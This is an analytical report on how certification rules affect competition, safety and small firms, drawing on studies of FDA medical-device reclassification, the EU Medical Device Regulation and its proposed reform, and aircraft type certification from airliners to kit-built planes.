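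For established devices, cheaper approval attracted more firms than any loss of buyer confidence drove away. But buyers often had decades of experience with these devices by the time the FDA relaxed the rules, so approval could still attract firms by making buyers more confident when a product is new. Rogers also measured entry, not market shares, so the study cannot show whether sales became less concentrated.

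### Injuries and the compliance defence

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of 0.25. The other two comparison groups gave similar but less certain estimates, and deaths and life-threatening events showed no consistent change. Some of the increase may reflect wider use of the devices, but Rogers could not check this because too few of the devices matched a procedure in the insurance data.

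After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reported harm fell. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would have been without the change. Patents were also more likely to mention safety.

Rogers's main explanation is that the makers lost a legal defence. An injured patient can sue a manufacturer under state law, but in the early 1990s courts often rejected such claims if the FDA had cleared or approved the device, holding that federal regulation overrode state law. His slides on an earlier version of the study list condoms, latex gloves and wound dressings among the products for which Class II clearance blocked claims. A maker of a Class I device has no clearance to cite in its defence, so it has more to lose from an injury.

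Two of Rogers's findings fit this explanation. Large companies increased their safety-related patenting more than small ones, which can escape part of a large damages award through bankruptcy. And safety did not detectably change when the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I in 2015. Most makers of those devices had already lost the defence, because the Supreme Court had weakened it for Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court confirmed that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims, so makers of Class III devices still have considerable protection.

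The date of *Lohr* is also a problem for the explanation. If the 1996 ruling exposed Class II makers to lawsuits, those that stayed in Class II lost much of their protection at about the same time as those that moved to Class I. The difference in liability between the two groups may therefore have been too small to explain such a large fall in injuries.

Fiedler suggests that changes in reporting may have distorted the results. The FDA's database of injuries began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, when many of the devices moved to Class I. Rogers's main estimate is that hospitalisations fell by 1.77 a year, although the average before the change was only 0.14. They could fall by that much only relative to the comparison devices, for which reports had risen. If the new reporting rules affected the two groups differently, some of the apparent gain in safety is an artefact. This would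 also explain the absence of any change in 2015.

Rogers replies that reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell. Recalls of the reclassified devices also eventually fell by about half relative to the comparison devices. But the recall data begin in 2000, after the changes, so they cannot show whether the two groups had similar recall rates beforehand. The evidence suggests that ending clearance for these low-risk devices did little harm, but it gives weaker support to the claim that this made them safer.

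Rogers's second explanation is the age of the technology. Once engineers know how a device tends to fail, they can write standards that prevent the failures, which leaves fewer problems for a review before sale to catch. He estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops increasing the share of serious events among reported incidents once the type has been on the market for about 30 years, and that the equivalent threshold for moves from Class II to Class I is 63 years. These thresholds are rough, and the first comes from only 25 device types. By the 30-year threshold, over 80 percent of current Class III types are old enough to move down.

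The FDA moved devices to a lower class that it already considered relatively safe for their original class, so relaxing the rules for other devices would not necessarily be safe. Fiedler doubts that the Class III results would extend to other Class III devices. The results are even weaker evidence about a new, high-risk product, because nobody has decades of injury reports for it and there may be no standards that could replace the review.

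### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device in a new category spent 34 percent longer in the approval process than the devices that followed it, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimates that this delay costs the pioneer at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that the regulatory process for medicines favours the first firm.

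Stern found that FDA approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was. They fell when the FDA published guidance on what evidence it wanted. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* summarises her results for nine kinds of device, for which approval took about 40 percent (6.1 months) less time after the guidance appeared.

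Small firms are less likely to be pioneers. The share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed them. Approval costs are a plausible reason, though small firms may also be unable to afford the research. If approval is the cause, certification can affect which firms invent new kinds of product even when the number of firms in the market stays the same. Published guidance would reduce this disadvantage without lowering safety standards.

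### The value of testing before sale

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to measure the benefit of testing as well as its cost. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open the arteries of the heart, using monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013. Notified bodies in the EU checked only whether a stent performed safely. The FDA also required evidence that the stent was effective, which often meant a large clinical trial.

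European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 in the United States. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81 percent never reached the American market, and the rest arrived there ten months later than in Europe. But doctors knew less about the stents sold only in Europe. Companies had published a clinical trial for 20 percent of them, with an average of 280 patients, compared with 85 percent of FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients.

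Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued the additional evidence by examining which stents European hospitals used during American trials. The hospitals' use of the stents being tested grew and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Their use of other stents showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

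Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would be best. Longer trials reduce the risk of choosing a bad stent, but they delay good ones and keep some off the market. In the model, the combined benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials lasted 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required. American policy was close to this optimum. Without any testing, many patients would have chosen another treatment and the market for stents would have been much smaller, as Leland's theory predicts.

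In the model, testing can also sharply reduce entry. With 12 extra months of trials, 76 new stents would reach the market over ten years if the trials only delayed them, but 32 would if companies also had to expect enough profit to pay for the trials. Patients still gained overall, because the first stents to disappear were on average the worst. Manufacturers already in the market gained too, because longer trials delayed their rivals. A safety rule can therefore both protect incumbents and benefit buyers.

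The size of the benefit depends on the cost of trials, which Grennan and Town put at $1.6 million a month, based on the survey by Makower and colleagues. If trials cost twice as much and companies have to recover the expense, the best amount of extra trial time falls from 16 months to 7. At five times the cost, extra trial time brings no overall benefit. The benefit also almost disappears if new stents vary only half as much in quality. This helps to reconcile the study with Rogers's results, because quality probably varies less among products of a mature type.

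Better monitoring after sale could replace some of the testing. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from clinical trials, at no extra cost, the gain estimated with the model would be 15 to 18 percent. That is an upper limit, since good monitoring is expensive.

The study covers one product with expert buyers, and it counts stents rather than their manufacturers. Both the EU and the United States required evidence of safety, so the study cannot directly compare certification with no certification.

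### Who makes software-based devices

*Who drives digital innovation?* (Foroughi and Stern, 2019) found that medical devices that relied on software came disproportionately from firms that already had experience in the same medical field, and from regions where such firms clustered. The study examined more than 35,000 devices that came to market in the United States from 2002 to 2016, and used the FDA's published summaries to identify the ones that relied on software. Software might have been expected to open the industry to newcomers, because it costs little to copy.

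Money was a poor substitute for experience. Foroughi and Stern estimate that a young company would need to double its venture capital to match the effect of increasing its recent experience with related digital devices by less than 10 percent. That experience includes knowledge of how to deal with the FDA and knowledge of the product and its users. All the moderate- and high-risk devices in the data had gone through FDA review, so there is no unregulated group that could be used to separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge. The data also end before most of today's AI-enabled devices reached the market.

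## The EU Medical Device Regulation and small manufacturers

Most of the American evidence on medical devices comes from rules that the FDA relaxed, whereas the European Union tightened its rules. Its Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect on 26 May 2021, requires more evidence before a device goes on sale, and it applies to devices that hospitals have bought for decades as well as to new ones. Small and medium-sized enterprises make up about 90 percent of Europe's roughly 38,000 medical technology companies, and most of them have fewer than 50 employees, so if certification drives out small firms, the effect should be visible here.

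### What changed in 2021

The MDR kept the EU's basic system from the 1990s, in which makers of most low-risk devices certify their own products and makers of riskier devices need certification from a notified body. After several scandals, including one over breast implants, lawmakers made the checks stricter. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) lists the main changes as stronger clinical evidence, more data collection once a device is in use, and tougher requirements under which notified bodies had to requalify. Some devices also moved to a higher risk class. Manufacturers surveyed for the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) expected about 15 percent of their older devices to need a notified body for the first time.

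To get a certificate, a maker applies to a notified body authorised for that type of device. If the notified body accepts the application, the two sign an agreement. The notified body then audits the maker's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, producing and monitoring its devices, and issues a quality-system certificate. For some devices, mainly the riskier ones, it also examines the technical file and issues a product certificate. The maker can then sell the device throughout the EU. Certificates last five years at most, and the maker pays for regular inspections during that time.

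The MDR also offers a route based on type examination, in which the notified body tests a sample of the device, but only six of the 17,507 certificates that notified bodies had issued by the end of October 2025 were for type examination. European device certification therefore resembles licensing a company. A newcomer must build a complete quality system before it can sell its first device, whereas an established firm can add a device to a system that its notified body already knows.

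The MDR gave older devices no general exemption, so their makers had to certify them again by a deadline. The EU has since moved that deadline to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says the extension was needed because hospitals risked losing devices they needed, as the requirements were much stricter, there were too few notified bodies, and many manufacturers were not ready.

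The postponement also shifted the cost of certification towards new devices. An older device can stay on sale under its old certificate if it meets certain conditions, but a new device needs an MDR certificate from the start. This temporary grandfathering favours incumbents in the same way as the exemption for existing cement plants.

### Notified bodies and waiting times

Notified bodies could not issue MDR certificates until the authorities had approved them under the new rules. Approval took 1,041 days on average, or almost three years, so very few were ready when the MDR took effect. The latest approvals took 745 days. By October 2025 there were 51 approved bodies, and the European Commission now considers their total capacity similar to what it was under the old rules.

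Even if there are enough notified bodies overall, there may be too few for some devices. Few are authorised to certify complex products such as active implants. Of 1,149 refused applications, 55 percent were for a device that the notified body was not authorised to certify.

Certification is still slow, and the two sides disagree about how slow. The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked how long it takes to obtain both a quality-system and a product certificate once the maker and the notified body have signed their agreement:

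| Time from agreement to certificates | Notified bodies | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0% | 6% |
| 6–12 months | 11% | 18% |
| 13–18 months | 53% | 21% |
| 19–24 months | 28% | 21% |
| Over 24 months | 8% | 33% |

The median maker took 6 to 12 months to prepare an application and then waited 2 to 3 months for an agreement. A maker at the median for both of these stages and the one after the agreement would need 27 to 39 months in total, though it could do some of the preparation while still developing the device.

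Manufacturers are responsible for part of the delay, and the Commission attributes about half of the certification time to them. In its survey of notified bodies, 71 percent said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Inexperience probably explains some of these errors, and newcomers have the least experience.

The delay may cost a start-up as much as the certificate does. At the financing costs in the earlier example (30 percent a year for a start-up, 8 percent for an established company), a two-year wait on a €1 million design costs the start-up €690,000 and the established company €166,000.

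### Two estimates of the cost of a certificate

The two official sources give very different costs for a quality-system certificate. The Commission's total-cost figures come from manufacturers and its fee figures come from notified bodies, while all the figures in the 2026 survey come from manufacturers.

| Quality-system certificate | Commission, average | 2026 survey, average | 2026 survey, median |
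|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the first certificate | €641,878 | €88,867 | €50,000 |
| Fees for the first certificate | €43,417 | €56,872 | €32,500 |
| Total yearly cost of maintaining it | €73,244 | €40,694 | €30,000 |
| Yearly fees for maintaining it | €23,469 | €29,343 | €22,350 |

The Commission's average for each maker's most recent certificate is higher still, at €882,988, which is ten times the 2026 survey's average for a first certificate.

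The mix of firms explains little of the gap. The two sets of figures seem to come from successive rounds of the same survey. The Commission's sample had 254 firms, 31 percent of them large, and the 2026 survey had 213, 24 percent of them large. The Commission found that large manufacturers paid 165 percent more than SMEs for their latest certificate, so a smaller share of large firms lowers the average. But if the firms that answered the cost question had the same mix of sizes as the whole sample in each round, the change would lower the average by only about 8 percent.

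Outliers could explain much more. The Austrian researchers discarded answers above €1 million, and the highest remaining figure for a quality-system certificate was €650,000, which is below the Commission's average for the latest certificate. In the Commission's data on diagnostic tests, which fall under a parallel regulation, a single answer raised the average for a first quality-system certificate from €131,823 to €1.2 million. Five makers had answered, and one of them reported a certificate that covered many devices and cost €5.5 million. The €882,988 figure comes from 56 makers. It would be the same if about eight of them had paid €5.5 million each and the rest had paid the 2026 average.

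The third explanation is that firms counted different costs. The Commission interpreted its figures as covering the whole burden of compliance, including clinical data, technical documents and staff time. Respondents to the 2026 survey were asked for the "direct" cost of each certificate. Fees are roughly the same in the two sources, so almost all of the difference is in manufacturers' other costs. In the 2026 survey, average total cost exceeds average fees by only €32,000, which would not pay for many months of an engineer's time, so many firms probably left out some of their staff costs.

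The 2026 median is therefore a better guide to what a typical firm pays directly, but it probably understates the full cost. The Commission's average includes more kinds of cost, but a few expensive certificates may skew it upward. Both samples are very small for an industry of 38,000 companies, and the Commission advises treating its figures as indicative.

Neither source shows how much of the cost is new. Manufacturers also paid notified bodies under the old rules, and the Commission has no reliable figures from that period for comparison.

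### The burden on small and large firms

A certificate lasts up to five years, and the few makers that had already renewed one paid about as much as for the first. Its yearly cost is therefore roughly a fifth of the price plus the cost of maintaining it. For a firm with a single quality-system certificate, the figures are:

| Estimate | Yearly cost | Share of €2 million in sales | Share of €200 million in sales |
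|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, average for the latest certificate | €249,800 | 12.5% | 0.12% |
| 2026 survey, average | €58,500 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 2026 survey, median | €40,000 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

On any of these estimates, the burden relative to sales is a hundred times heavier for the small firm than for a firm with a hundred times its sales. This calculation uses the same method as R Street's and exaggerates the difference, because the larger firm usually has more products to certify.

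Suppose the small firm also needs one product certificate and the large firm needs twenty. At the 2026 medians, a product certificate costs €50,000 a year, which brings the total to 4.5 percent of sales for the small firm and 0.5 percent for the large one. At the Commission's averages, the totals are 18.8 percent and 1.4 percent. The small firm's burden is now 9 to 14 times as heavy. If the large firm had a hundred products with sales of €2 million each, it would have no advantage on product certificates, but it would still save on the quality system, which it pays for once.

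The Commission's staffing figures also suggest that compliance costs rise with firm size, but more slowly than sales. The average SME in its sample had 20 full-time-equivalent staff working on compliance, and the average large firm had 167, about eight times as many. Large medical device companies often sell far more than eight times as much as small ones.

The evaluation lists lower notified-body fees for micro and small firms among the possible savings, but how much they would help depends on which set of costs is used. At the 2026 medians, fees make up about 70 percent of the yearly cost of a quality-system certificate, so halving them would save the small firm about €14,000 a year. On the Commission's figures, fees make up only about 13 percent, so halving them would cut the cost by about 6.5 percent.

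### Devices that makers withdrew

The cement and stent examples were about whether to enter a market. The MDR also applies to existing devices, so it can make firms leave as well. The maker of a 20-year-old bone screw recovered its development costs long ago, but it now has to decide whether future sales will cover the cost of certifying the screw again.

In the 2026 survey, 73 of 152 device manufacturers had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. They could give several reasons:

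| Reason for withdrawing devices | Makers, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval | 46 |
| Low sales volume | 37 |
| Low profitability | 19 |
| Replacement by a newer product | 16 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 14 |

These answers suggest that sales per product matter more than the size of the company. If a screw earns its maker €30,000 a year before certification costs, and its product certificate costs €50,000 a year, a multinational has as much reason to drop it as a workshop does. The workshop is more vulnerable because it may have only three products. Withdrawals can also concentrate a narrow market without any company closing. If two of the four makers of an unusual implant stop selling it, hospitals that need it have half as many suppliers.

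The survey counts a firm that dropped one catalogue item out of thousands the same as a firm that dropped half its range. It also misses companies that closed before they could answer. Only five of the 73 makers said they had withdrawn devices for rare diseases or other small groups of patients. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities if an interruption in supply could harm patients. The Commission had received about 40 such warnings when it wrote its evaluation, and about a third of them concerned devices with no alternative.

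More withdrawals may follow, because many manufacturers have not yet had to decide. By October 2025, 38 percent of manufacturers had MDR certificates for at most a tenth of the devices they planned to keep selling. In a 2024 survey by the industry association MedTech Europe, which the Commission cites, only 52 percent of manufacturers intended to move their devices for rare diseases to the new rules. Manufacturers benefit from predicting shortages while lawmakers consider a reform, so what they withdraw by the 2027 and 2028 deadlines will be better evidence than their stated plans.

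### Is the regulation to blame?

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) says that compliance costs are "disproportionate and unevenly distributed" and fall most heavily on SMEs and makers of niche devices. The cost figures support this. But the full evaluation concludes that nobody can yet credibly estimate how far the regulations alone have affected the availability of devices, because there is no complete count of the devices on sale before or after 2021, and the pandemic disrupted supply chains, clinical trials and audits at the same time.

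Much of the evidence also comes from voluntary respondents, and firms with a grievance are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about a regulation. SMEs made up 69 percent of the companies in the Commission's sample but about 90 percent of the industry, so the averages may underweight the smallest firms.

Some withdrawals would have happened without the MDR, since manufacturers regularly drop old products. Diagnostic tests came under their own stricter regulation in 2022, and 30 of the 49 test makers in the 2026 survey had since stopped selling some tests, a higher share than among makers of other devices. None of the 30 cited the cost of reapproval. They mostly cited low sales and replacement by newer products. Low sales may mean that a test did not sell enough to be worth certifying again, but the answers show that a count of withdrawals cannot be used as a count of products lost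 to the regulation.

A reported loss of more than 10,000 small manufacturers in Germany is even weaker evidence. The count starts in 2014, seven years before the MDR took effect. The loss would also equal more than a quarter of all medical technology companies now in Europe, so part of it may come from a change in which firms the statistics include.

The evidence on innovation is mixed. In a study by the consultancy Ernst & Young for the Commission, based on 470 survey responses from the winter of 2023–24, 60 percent of respondents said the MDR did not encourage the launch of highly innovative devices. The Commission also reports that companies increasingly launch new devices elsewhere first, particularly in the United States. But patent applications for medical devices rose by 19 percent between 2017 and 2024, and the European market kept growing by about 6 percent a year. Neither figure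 shows what would have happened under the old rules, and sales can grow while the number of sellers falls.

The reported fall in EU-first launches was steeper among large firms than among small ones. If the MDR discouraged only firms that could not afford it, small firms should have shown the steeper fall. Large firms probably moved more launches because they already have staff and customers in the United States and can easily change the order of their launches, whereas a small European firm may have to start at home. The place of first launch is therefore weak evidence of which firms the MDR hurts most.

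A better test would resemble Rogers's study of the FDA. The MDR moved some types of device to a higher class and left similar types where they were, so researchers could compare the number of makers of each before and after 2021. The comparison would show the effect of the higher class, but not of the stricter evidence requirements that applied to both groups. The long transition also complicates the test, because a firm that will eventually leave can keep selling on its old certificate until 2027 or 2028.

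Such a study could also measure concentration, which surveys of costs and withdrawals cannot. A Commission decision requires manufacturers to use Eudamed, the EU's device database, from 28 May 2026. Once registration is complete, researchers will be able to count the companies that offer each type of device. They will still need sales figures to calculate an HHI, and they will have no equally complete register from before 2021 to compare it with.

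### The reform proposal

The Commission did not wait for such a study. In December 2025 it proposed to simplify the MDR and the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. These are the changes that matter most for competition:

| Proposed change | Firms likely to gain most |
|---|---|
| Certificates no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies carry out periodic reviews instead | Firms that already hold certificates |
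| Notified bodies do less checking of low- and medium-risk devices | Makers with many such devices, and entrants |
| Makers can use more kinds of clinical data, and can more often rely on data from an equivalent device | Firms that cannot afford their own trials |
| Some software and reusable surgical instruments move to a lower class | Software start-ups and small instrument makers |
| Older devices for rare diseases can stay on sale under their old approval, subject to conditions | Incumbents |
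| New devices for rare diseases, and breakthrough devices, get priority review and expert advice | Entrants with unusual products |

Ending five-year certificates would mainly save incumbents money, because an entrant would still have to pay for its first certificate before selling anything. In the 2026 survey, the median renewal of a quality-system certificate cost €65,500, or about €13,000 a year over five years, though the periodic reviews would use up part of the saving.

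Another proposed change would give makers and notified bodies a legal basis for discussing an application before and after the maker submits it. This should help newcomers, who know least about what a notified body expects. But the benefit may be modest, since 76 percent of the notified bodies that already hold such discussions estimated that the discussions shortened certification by less than a quarter or not at all.

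The European Commission estimates that its proposals would save more than €3 billion a year. That would average about €79,000 for each of Europe's medical technology companies, though large firms with many certificates would presumably save much more than small ones. The Commission published a separate estimate of the savings instead of carrying out a formal impact assessment, arguing that the matter was urgent and the measures had no viable alternatives.

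Some changes do not need a new law. When the Commission published its evaluation, it was planning implementing rules to make notified bodies apply their requirements more uniformly. It also planned to extend the list of well-established technologies, which are exempt from some requirements. The list had contained the same 12 technologies since the MDR's adoption.

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee kept most of the proposal. As of late November 2026, the full Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). National health ministers have agreed on their own position, as Pharmazeutische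 Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position* reports.

The German testing association TÜV-Verband warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the ministers' version would reduce independent checks and leave gaps in safety. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks, but the warning could still be right. Rogers found little harm when the FDA stopped reviewing some low-risk devices, but found a rise in reported hospitalisations after it moved riskier devices to a lower class. The European reform's effect on safety will probably depend on which devices receive fewer checks.

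## Type certification of aircraft

Thousands of companies make medical devices, but Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner would keep the number of makers small under any rules, so this strictly certified market is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. The effect of certification is easier to see among light aircraft, because some can be sold without it.

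### From application to production

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the system for building it. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases, which involve these main steps:

1. The maker briefs the FAA on the design and applies for a type certificate. Anyone may apply. According to O'Reilly's *7.12 Type Certification*, the date of the application determines which version of the safety rules the design must meet.
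2. The FAA and the maker agree on the list of rules that apply. If the aircraft has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
3. They agree on how the maker will prove compliance with each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
4. The maker produces the evidence. FAA staff check it, or the FAA delegates the checking to the maker's own employees.
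5. FAA pilots fly the aircraft.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate and, after auditing the maker's quality system, a production certificate.

The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that the holder of a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft without further proof of the design. Certification is therefore almost entirely a fixed cost. Inexperience can multiply that cost, because a firm that starts building before settling which rules apply and how it will show compliance may have to redesign what it has built.

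Approval in one country does not automatically count in another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviews foreign designs itself, in a process called validation, which goes faster when EASA trusts the original certifier.

### Updating an old design

A maker that modifies a certified aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate. According to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*, this approves both the modification and its effect on the original design. A significantly changed aircraft must meet current rules, except that the maker can follow older ones for parts the change does not affect or where compliance would be impractical. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified in 2017 through an amendment to the 737's 1967 type certificate. A rival with a new design must meet current rules for the whole aircraft.

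In 2011, Boeing's finance chief estimated that the airframe work for updating the 737 would cost 10 to 15 percent of the $10 billion to $12 billion cost of developing a new aircraft. Most of the saving came from Boeing already having a fuselage, a factory and suppliers. The amended certificate provided a smaller saving by sparing Boeing some tests.

It also helps preserve fleet commonality, the savings an airline makes by flying similar aircraft. Pilots qualified on one version of the 737 need only limited training for the next, and mechanics can use many of the same tools and parts. An entrant's aircraft has to be good enough to make up for losing these savings.

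Updates can still take a long time. Boeing launched the 777X, a new version of its 777, in 2013 and planned to deliver the first in 2020. The timetable was still uncertain in September 2026, according to Guillot (2026) in *L’EDITO. Le calendrier du 777X se tend encore davantage pour Boeing*. Congress also tightened the amendment process after two crashes of the 737 MAX. The law, as published on CustomsMobile, requires applicants to disclose all the new systems and changes they know of in a single document at the start.

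### Why two firms make most large airliners

Benkard (2004), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, attributes the industry's concentration to high entry costs and learning by doing. Workers need far more hours to build the first copies of an airliner than later ones, so a maker has to sell early copies at a loss to gain the experience that makes later ones cheaper. For almost all of the L-1011's 14-year production run, Lockheed sold the plane for less than it cost to build. It lost about $2.5 billion on production, on top of $2.5 billion spent on development.

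Lockheed's production losses came after it had its certificate. If certification had made up as much as a fifth of the development cost, it would have been a tenth of the $5 billion total. In the free-entry model, removing a cost of that size would make room for a third firm in a two-firm market only if that market could already support about 2.8 firms. This estimate is rough because the model ignores learning by doing and nobody has published a reliable figure for certification's share of the development cost.

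Benkard's model treats the cost of entry as a single sum, so it cannot show how many firms there would be without certification. It reproduces the industry's high concentration and Lockheed's apparently irrational prices. It also implies that a legal cap on any firm's market share would very probably leave society, and buyers in particular, worse off, because when learning curves are steep, dividing production among more firms leaves each with less experience.

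The industry's history also suggests that certification was not the main cause of its concentration. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas knew how to certify airliners, but Lockheed stopped making them after its losses on the L-1011, and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Bombardier of Canada certified its new CSeries jet in 2015. Less than three years later, short of money and orders, it gave Airbus control of the programme and received no cash for the stake. Airbus renamed the aircraft the A220 and is now extending the design, next with a version that has more seats, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus expects 160-seater A220-300 certification in 2028*.

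Subsidies helped Airbus become the second large maker, which made a third less necessary, or at least less likely. Benkard notes that European governments backed many failed attempts to build an aircraft industry before Airbus succeeded. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001) estimates that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 percent after a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited such support. That estimate is for two established firms, and a subsidy probably matters more to an entrant, which has to pay for development and early losses before it has any other income.

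Irwin and Pavcnik also simulated the arrival of the very large Airbus A380 and found that it would take more sales from Airbus's existing wide-bodied aircraft than from Boeing's 747. An incumbent therefore has a commercial reason to prefer updating its existing aircraft over launching new designs, even if certification costs nothing.

This evidence indicates that certification contributed much less to the duopoly than development and learning costs did, though it may have had a larger effect on firms that had never certified an airliner.

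### Mitsubishi's SpaceJet

In 2008, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched a programme to build a regional jet with about 90 seats. It planned to deliver the first jet in 2013 but cancelled the programme in February 2023 without having delivered any. ch-aviation puts the development cost at about ¥1 trillion ($7.6 billion).

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *完成機事業への取組みと課題* (2023), a presentation to a Japanese government council, explains why the company's aircraft was delayed. The company had to stop manufacturing because it had no agreed plan for proving that the aircraft met the rules, and in 2012 it postponed the first delivery. In 2017 it announced that it would have to move some of the electronic equipment and redesign the wiring to meet the latest safety standards. These two problems account for more than half of the total delay by then. Other delays came from a change of wing material, late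 equipment and software, and design changes after production had begun.

Mitsubishi's previous experience was mostly with a business jet from around 1980. Modern airliners depend so heavily on software that a maker cannot test every situation on a real aircraft. It has to prove safety partly through analysis and the quality of its development process. Mitsubishi hired foreign specialists who knew how to do this, but concluded it had hired them too late.

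When the company cancelled the jet, it considered certification about 70 percent complete and expected to need around ¥100 billion a year for several more years. Three to five years at that rate would have added 30 to 50 percent to what it had already spent. That cost included finishing the aircraft as well as certifying it, and the jet would have needed safe wiring even if certification weren't required.

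A certificate would not have solved Mitsubishi's sales problem either. Contracts between the big American airlines and their pilots limit the size of jets their regional partners can fly. Forecast International's *MHI Discontinues SpaceJet Regional Aircraft Program* gives the usual limit as 86,000 pounds, whereas the first SpaceJet model weighed 94,358 pounds fully loaded. Mitsubishi expected to spend several more years after certification developing a model for that market. The same limits led even Embraer, an established Brazilian maker with plenty of certification experience, to postpone its E175-E2.

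About 80 percent of the SpaceJet's equipment came from foreign suppliers, and Mitsubishi doubted they would give it enough support while busy with other makers' aircraft. Certification difficulties made the programme slower and more expensive, and together with these problems they may have been decisive. But Mitsubishi saw no profitable business even with a certificate.

Mitsubishi acquired a line of certified jets in 2020 by buying Bombardier's older CRJ programme. It no longer makes new CRJs, but it supports the existing fleet and hopes to use its role as certificate holder to maintain relations with foreign regulators. Buying a certified design lets a rich entrant avoid some of the cost of certification, but it does not add another maker to the market.

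### COMAC's C919

The state-owned Chinese manufacturer COMAC has enough government support to survive the losses that defeated private companies. Its C919 competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Chinese regulators certified the plane in 2022, and it entered service in 2023.

COMAC hoped for European certification in 2025. In April 2025, EASA's executive director said it would take three to six years, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. That implies a date between 2028 and 2031. ch-aviation reported at the time that COMAC had not formally applied, so EASA may not be responsible for all of the delay.

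EASA pilots began flying China's C919 in January 2026. By July they were close to finishing and had found "no major hardware risks", according to two sources quoted in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). The flights are part of the third of EASA's four steps towards certification, which the sources did not expect soon. In late November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described the approval as a multi-year process.

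Lack of Western approval restricts the C919's market. Chen (2026), in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*, quotes a Malaysian airline executive who said that Western certification would improve the aircraft's prospects. Many countries' regulators rely on European or American reviews, so EASA's certificate could open markets far beyond Europe. Leland's theory predicts that buyers will value this assurance.

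COMAC has instead sought approval country by country for its smaller C909. Indonesia required 100 hours of proving flights and emergency evacuation demonstrations, and Laos issued its own acceptance certificate. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam now operate nine C909s, but that no foreign airline has yet introduced the C919.

The wait for European approval cannot explain the C919's slow start in China, where the aircraft does not need that approval. COMAC had delivered only 37 C919s by July 2026, whereas Airbus delivers about 600 A320-family aircraft in a typical year. Production is therefore an important limit too. Fortune (2024) also reported that no European airline had asked EASA to speed up its review.

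Certification can also become a bargaining tool between governments. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that Airbus deliveries in China were late because of Europe's slow review of the C919. If the claim is true, the delay in certifying a new competitor also hurt Airbus, an incumbent.

### Light aircraft under three sets of rules

A light aircraft costs far less to develop than an airliner, so certification should take up a larger share of the cost of entry. American law also lets makers avoid it in two ways:

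| Route to market | Who answers for the design | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Type-certified aircraft | The FAA approves it | Few limits on use |
| Light-sport aircraft | The maker declares that it meets industry standards | Limits on size, speed and use |
| Kit-built aircraft | No approval of the design, though the finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate | An amateur must do most of the building |

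The FAA created the light-sport category in 2004 for small aircraft with at most two seats. Within about ten years, makers had introduced more than a hundred models, most of which sold in very small numbers. By contrast, a few companies, including Cirrus, Cessna's owner Textron, Piper and Diamond, sell most new type-certified aircraft with piston engines. This fits the prediction that cheaper entry leads to more makers, but light-sport aircraft are also simpler to design, which could explain some of the difference.

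A new Cessna 172, a type-certified four-seater, costs more than $400,000, while many factory-built light-sport aircraft cost less than half as much, partly because they are smaller. Cessna's own light-sport model, the two-seat Skycatcher, sold poorly, and the company abandoned it in 2013. Being a large incumbent did not guarantee success, even in a market where Cessna could certify its own product.

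Kit-built aircraft have a worse safety record. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that they made up about 10 percent of the general aviation fleet in 2011 but accounted for 15 percent of its accidents and 21 percent of its fatal accidents. They had about 2.4 times as many fatal accidents per aircraft as the rest of the fleet. The difference per hour flown was probably larger, since kit-built aircraft fly less.

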